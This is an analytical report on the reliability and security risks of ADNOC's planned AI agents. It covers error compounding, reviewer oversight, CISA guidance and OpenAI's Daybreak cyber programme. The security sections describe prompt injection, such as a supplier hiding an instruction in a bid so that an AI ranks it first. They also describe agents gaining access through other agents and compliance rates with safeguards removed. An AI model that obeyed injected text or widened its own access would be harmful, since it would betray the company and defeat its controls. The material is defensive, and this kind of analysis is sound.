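A field plan has many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the result. If each step is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n steps is 1 − pⁿ. For 20 steps that are each right 99% of the time, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty plans would miss errors in about 3.6% of all plans.

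| Steps | Each step right | Plans with an error | Plans with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 13% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 9.5% | 1.9% |

Cutting the agents' error rate per step by a factor of ten improves the reliability of the 20-step plan more than the reviewer does.

Comparing many plans can increase the risk of choosing a faulty one, because an error that makes a plan look better than it is also makes the agent more likely to pick it. Suppose 1% of layouts contain an error that adds $200 million to their net present value, and the true values of all the layouts differ by less than that. Among 200 layouts, there is an 87% chance that at least one has the error, in which case the agent would rank a faulty layout first and the engineer would receive it.

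Real mistakes are rarely independent. If one well record has the wrong units, every step that uses it will be wrong. Rerunning the analysis would repeat the error, so comparing the answers would not reveal it. In the SINTEF experiment, one omitted setting led two of the three agents to the same wrong assumption.

The reviewer's 80% catch rate can mislead in a similar way. In a hypothetical batch of 20 faulty plans, 15 have obvious errors and 5 have subtle ones. She catches all the obvious errors and one subtle one, or 16 of 20. If ADNOC then added an automatic check that removed the 15 obvious errors before she saw the plans, she would still catch only one of the five subtle errors, so four faulty plans would get through, as before. Applying the 80% rate to those five plans would wrongly predict that only one would get through.

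Agents can also keep errors from carrying into later steps by checking their own work. For example, if a simulator rejects an impossible pressure, the agent can correct it before the next step. The 18% figure therefore illustrates the danger and is not a forecast for ADNOC.

### How reliable are agents on long tasks?

In a March 2025 study, METR, a research group that tests AI models, timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that took people about an hour, and 80% of the time on tasks that took them about 15 minutes. Newer models can handle far longer tasks, but an oil company will still care more about the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time than the length it can complete 50% of the time.

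Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, showed later that year that the results roughly fit a simple rule: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. If the rule holds for field planning, ADNOC should divide a plan into short pieces and check each one before the next begins.

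In a 2025 paper on long-horizon execution, Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested whether one mistake leads to others. They gave language models the very easy job of keeping a running total over many steps, and supplied all the information needed. When they put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. ADNOC will presumably use reasoning models, but it would still be sensible to restart an agent from checked results after a mistake rather than let it continue with a faulty record.

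In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran a broader test of professional work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture and product design. They judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version, and the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old and current agents would probably do better, but the types of failure are still informative. Some agents delivered unusable files, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. A field plan could be inconsistent in a similar way if it gave a pipeline one capacity in the production forecast and another in the cost estimate. An ordinary program can catch that by comparing the two numbers.

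None of these tests involved oil. The closest engineering evidence is still the Stanford work on simulation inputs, where all 20 attempts passed once ordinary code prepared the inputs. This suggests that reliability depends heavily on how much of the workflow ADNOC leaves to a language model.

### Do people notice a machine's mistakes?

Much of the best-controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to each of 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were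 about 23 percentage points lower.

ADNOC's engineers may do better, because they can rerun a simulation and they work on a plan for weeks rather than minutes. But doctors often learn of a mistake sooner, since a patient who receives the wrong treatment may soon get worse, while a badly placed well may look fine for five years.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Researchers at four Polish clinics studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 2025 study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall. ADNOC could guard against this by having engineers plan a small field without agents every year.

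ADNOC could also measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. ADNOC could plant 20 realistic errors in draft plans over a year. If reviewers caught only 11, managers would know that their approval was less reliable than assumed. Reviewers could also write down their own rough estimate of a field's output before seeing the agent's figure. They would then have a reason to investigate a large difference instead of explaining it away.

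### Agents that advise and agents that control

If an agent only recommends closing a valve, people have time to find its mistake, but they may not if it can close the valve itself. The November announcement describes agents that make recommendations. ADNOC said in a statement quoted by Webindia123 that the platform will "support our experts", and no account of the agreement mentions sending commands to equipment.

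ADNOC has been more ambitious elsewhere, as in its agreement with Microsoft on agents for autonomous operations. It also uses RoboWell, an AIQ system that adjusts wells automatically as conditions change. RoboWell has a much narrower job than a general-purpose agent, so engineers can test it more completely.

The boundary between advising and controlling can disappear without any formal decision to remove it. Suppose an agent recommends 300 choke settings each morning and an operator accepts them all with one click. The agent is then in effect choosing the settings, even though the operator is formally in charge. The same is true if an agent writes a schedule that a control system loads overnight. ADNOC could watch for this by recording how long operators take to accept recommendations and how often they reject them. A month with no rejections could mean that the recommendations were excellent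 or that nobody was reading them, and ADNOC could find out which by planting errors and checking whether operators catch them.

### What security agencies recommend

The main official guidance on AI and industrial equipment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American cyber security and infrastructure agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The UAE did not take part, so the guidance is good advice for ADNOC but not binding.

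It has four principles, which SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* lists. Applied to ADNOC, they would mean roughly the following:

- Understand the risks of AI. Operators should know, for instance, that a language model can give a confident answer about a valve that doesn't exist.
- Consider whether AI suits the task. A simple alarm may be a better way to detect high pressure than an agent.
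- Set up governance. Somebody must own each system, test it regularly and have the power to switch it off.
- Build safety and security into the system. Cyber Compliance Watch, a secondary source, includes human oversight and plans for responding to incidents under this principle.

CISA warns that a model of an industrial process can drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate as the equipment changes. For example, a program that learned a pump's normal vibration when the pump was new may raise false alarms or miss a real fault five years later. CISA also warns that AI can lead to a safety process being bypassed. The guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology, which is consistent with the last row of the table of decisions above.

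In the spring of 2026, six agencies in five of those countries followed with separate guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026) warns that agents' autonomy and connections to other systems can cause "privilege escalation, emergent behaviors, and accountability gaps". Privilege escalation means gaining more access than an administrator intended. For example, an agent that is not allowed to read trading plans could ask for them from an agent that is. Frontier's permissions limit each agent, so ADNOC would also have to test what its agents can obtain from each other.

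The agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Field planning carries little physical risk, because a bad draft cannot cause an explosion, but it is riskier financially, because a bad plan that ADNOC approves could waste billions of dollars. Searching old reports would be a safer first task than designing a field.

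### What an intruder could reach

Two attacks on companies in Saudi Arabia show why oil companies separate their networks. In 2012 the Shamoon malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, but oil production continued because the wells and plants ran on separate systems. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, which shut down equipment to prevent accidents. Their malware, later named Triton, tripped the controllers and stopped the plant. The intruders could instead have disabled the protection without anybody noticing.

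ADNOC's plan favours broad access because its agents become more useful as they connect to more systems. If an agent can read well data, refinery plans, tanker schedules and trading positions, an intruder who takes control of it can read all four. Using a separate agent for each system would limit the damage, but someone would have to decide what the agents may pass to each other. ADNOC could connect its operational technology to the agents through a one-way link that sends readings out and physically cannot carry anything back.

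An attacker may be able to manipulate an AI system without breaking into it, by placing instructions in a document the system reads. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and cannot always tell them apart. For example, a supplier could add a sentence to a bid telling any AI that reads it to rank the bid first, in white letters on a white page so that a person would not notice it.

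The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it can access private data, read material from outsiders and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities makes it much harder for an attacker to steal data through the agent. ADNOC could therefore let one agent read suppliers' bids without access to the company's trading plans, and let another read the trading plans without contact with the outside world. A filter for suspicious instructions would also help, but it should not be the only defence, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version gets through.

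More capable models make a hijacked agent more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra because the model reached "critical hacking abilities" in safety tests. If ADNOC uses Astra to plan fields, a hijacked agent could have hacking skills that planning doesn't require, and limits on its access would matter more.

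### Daybreak Blue

The agreement also gives ADNOC help with cyber defence. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who protect computer systems, and Daybreak Blue is the more basic of its two tiers. OpenAI introduced the tiers on 10 August 2026.

OpenAI normally screens requests about cyber security and blocks those that look dangerous, but this can also stop a defender who has a good reason to ask how a piece of malware works. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes this screening from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Members can use them to look for flaws in code, analyse malware, respond to attacks and test fixes. OpenAI clearly states that Blue switches off the system-level safeguards, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Blue as having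 them. The models still refuse some requests because of their training.

Daybreak Red, the second tier, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for advanced security research. OpenAI tested how often each option would carry out requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
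| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue therefore hardly changes what the model will do for someone who wants to attack a system. This is reassuring if a member's account is stolen, but ADNOC would need Red, or a specialist firm, to run realistic test attacks on its own networks. The general model did, however, do better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

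OpenAI admits only approved individuals and organisations to Daybreak, checks their identity and monitors their use. Participants include NATO's communications agency. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That figure indicates heavy use but doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also opened the programme to Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Neither source specifies Blue or Red.

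The discoveries that OpenAI advertises came from GPT-5.6-Cyber, so they are evidence for Red rather than Blue. They include a serious flaw, which Google has fixed, in the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. OpenAI has not published a comparable list for Blue.

Finding flaws is also only part of the work. ADNOC can update an office laptop overnight, but it may have to wait for the next planned shutdown to update a controller at a gas plant. If Blue found 50 flaws in that controller's software, engineers would need to know which ones an intruder could reach and how to block access until they could install the fixes.

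OpenAI advises members to run security agents in isolated environments, without access to "sensitive production systems or the open internet". For ADNOC, that means testing a copy of a plant's controller in a laboratory, because an agent looking for flaws in the live controller could accidentally shut down the plant.
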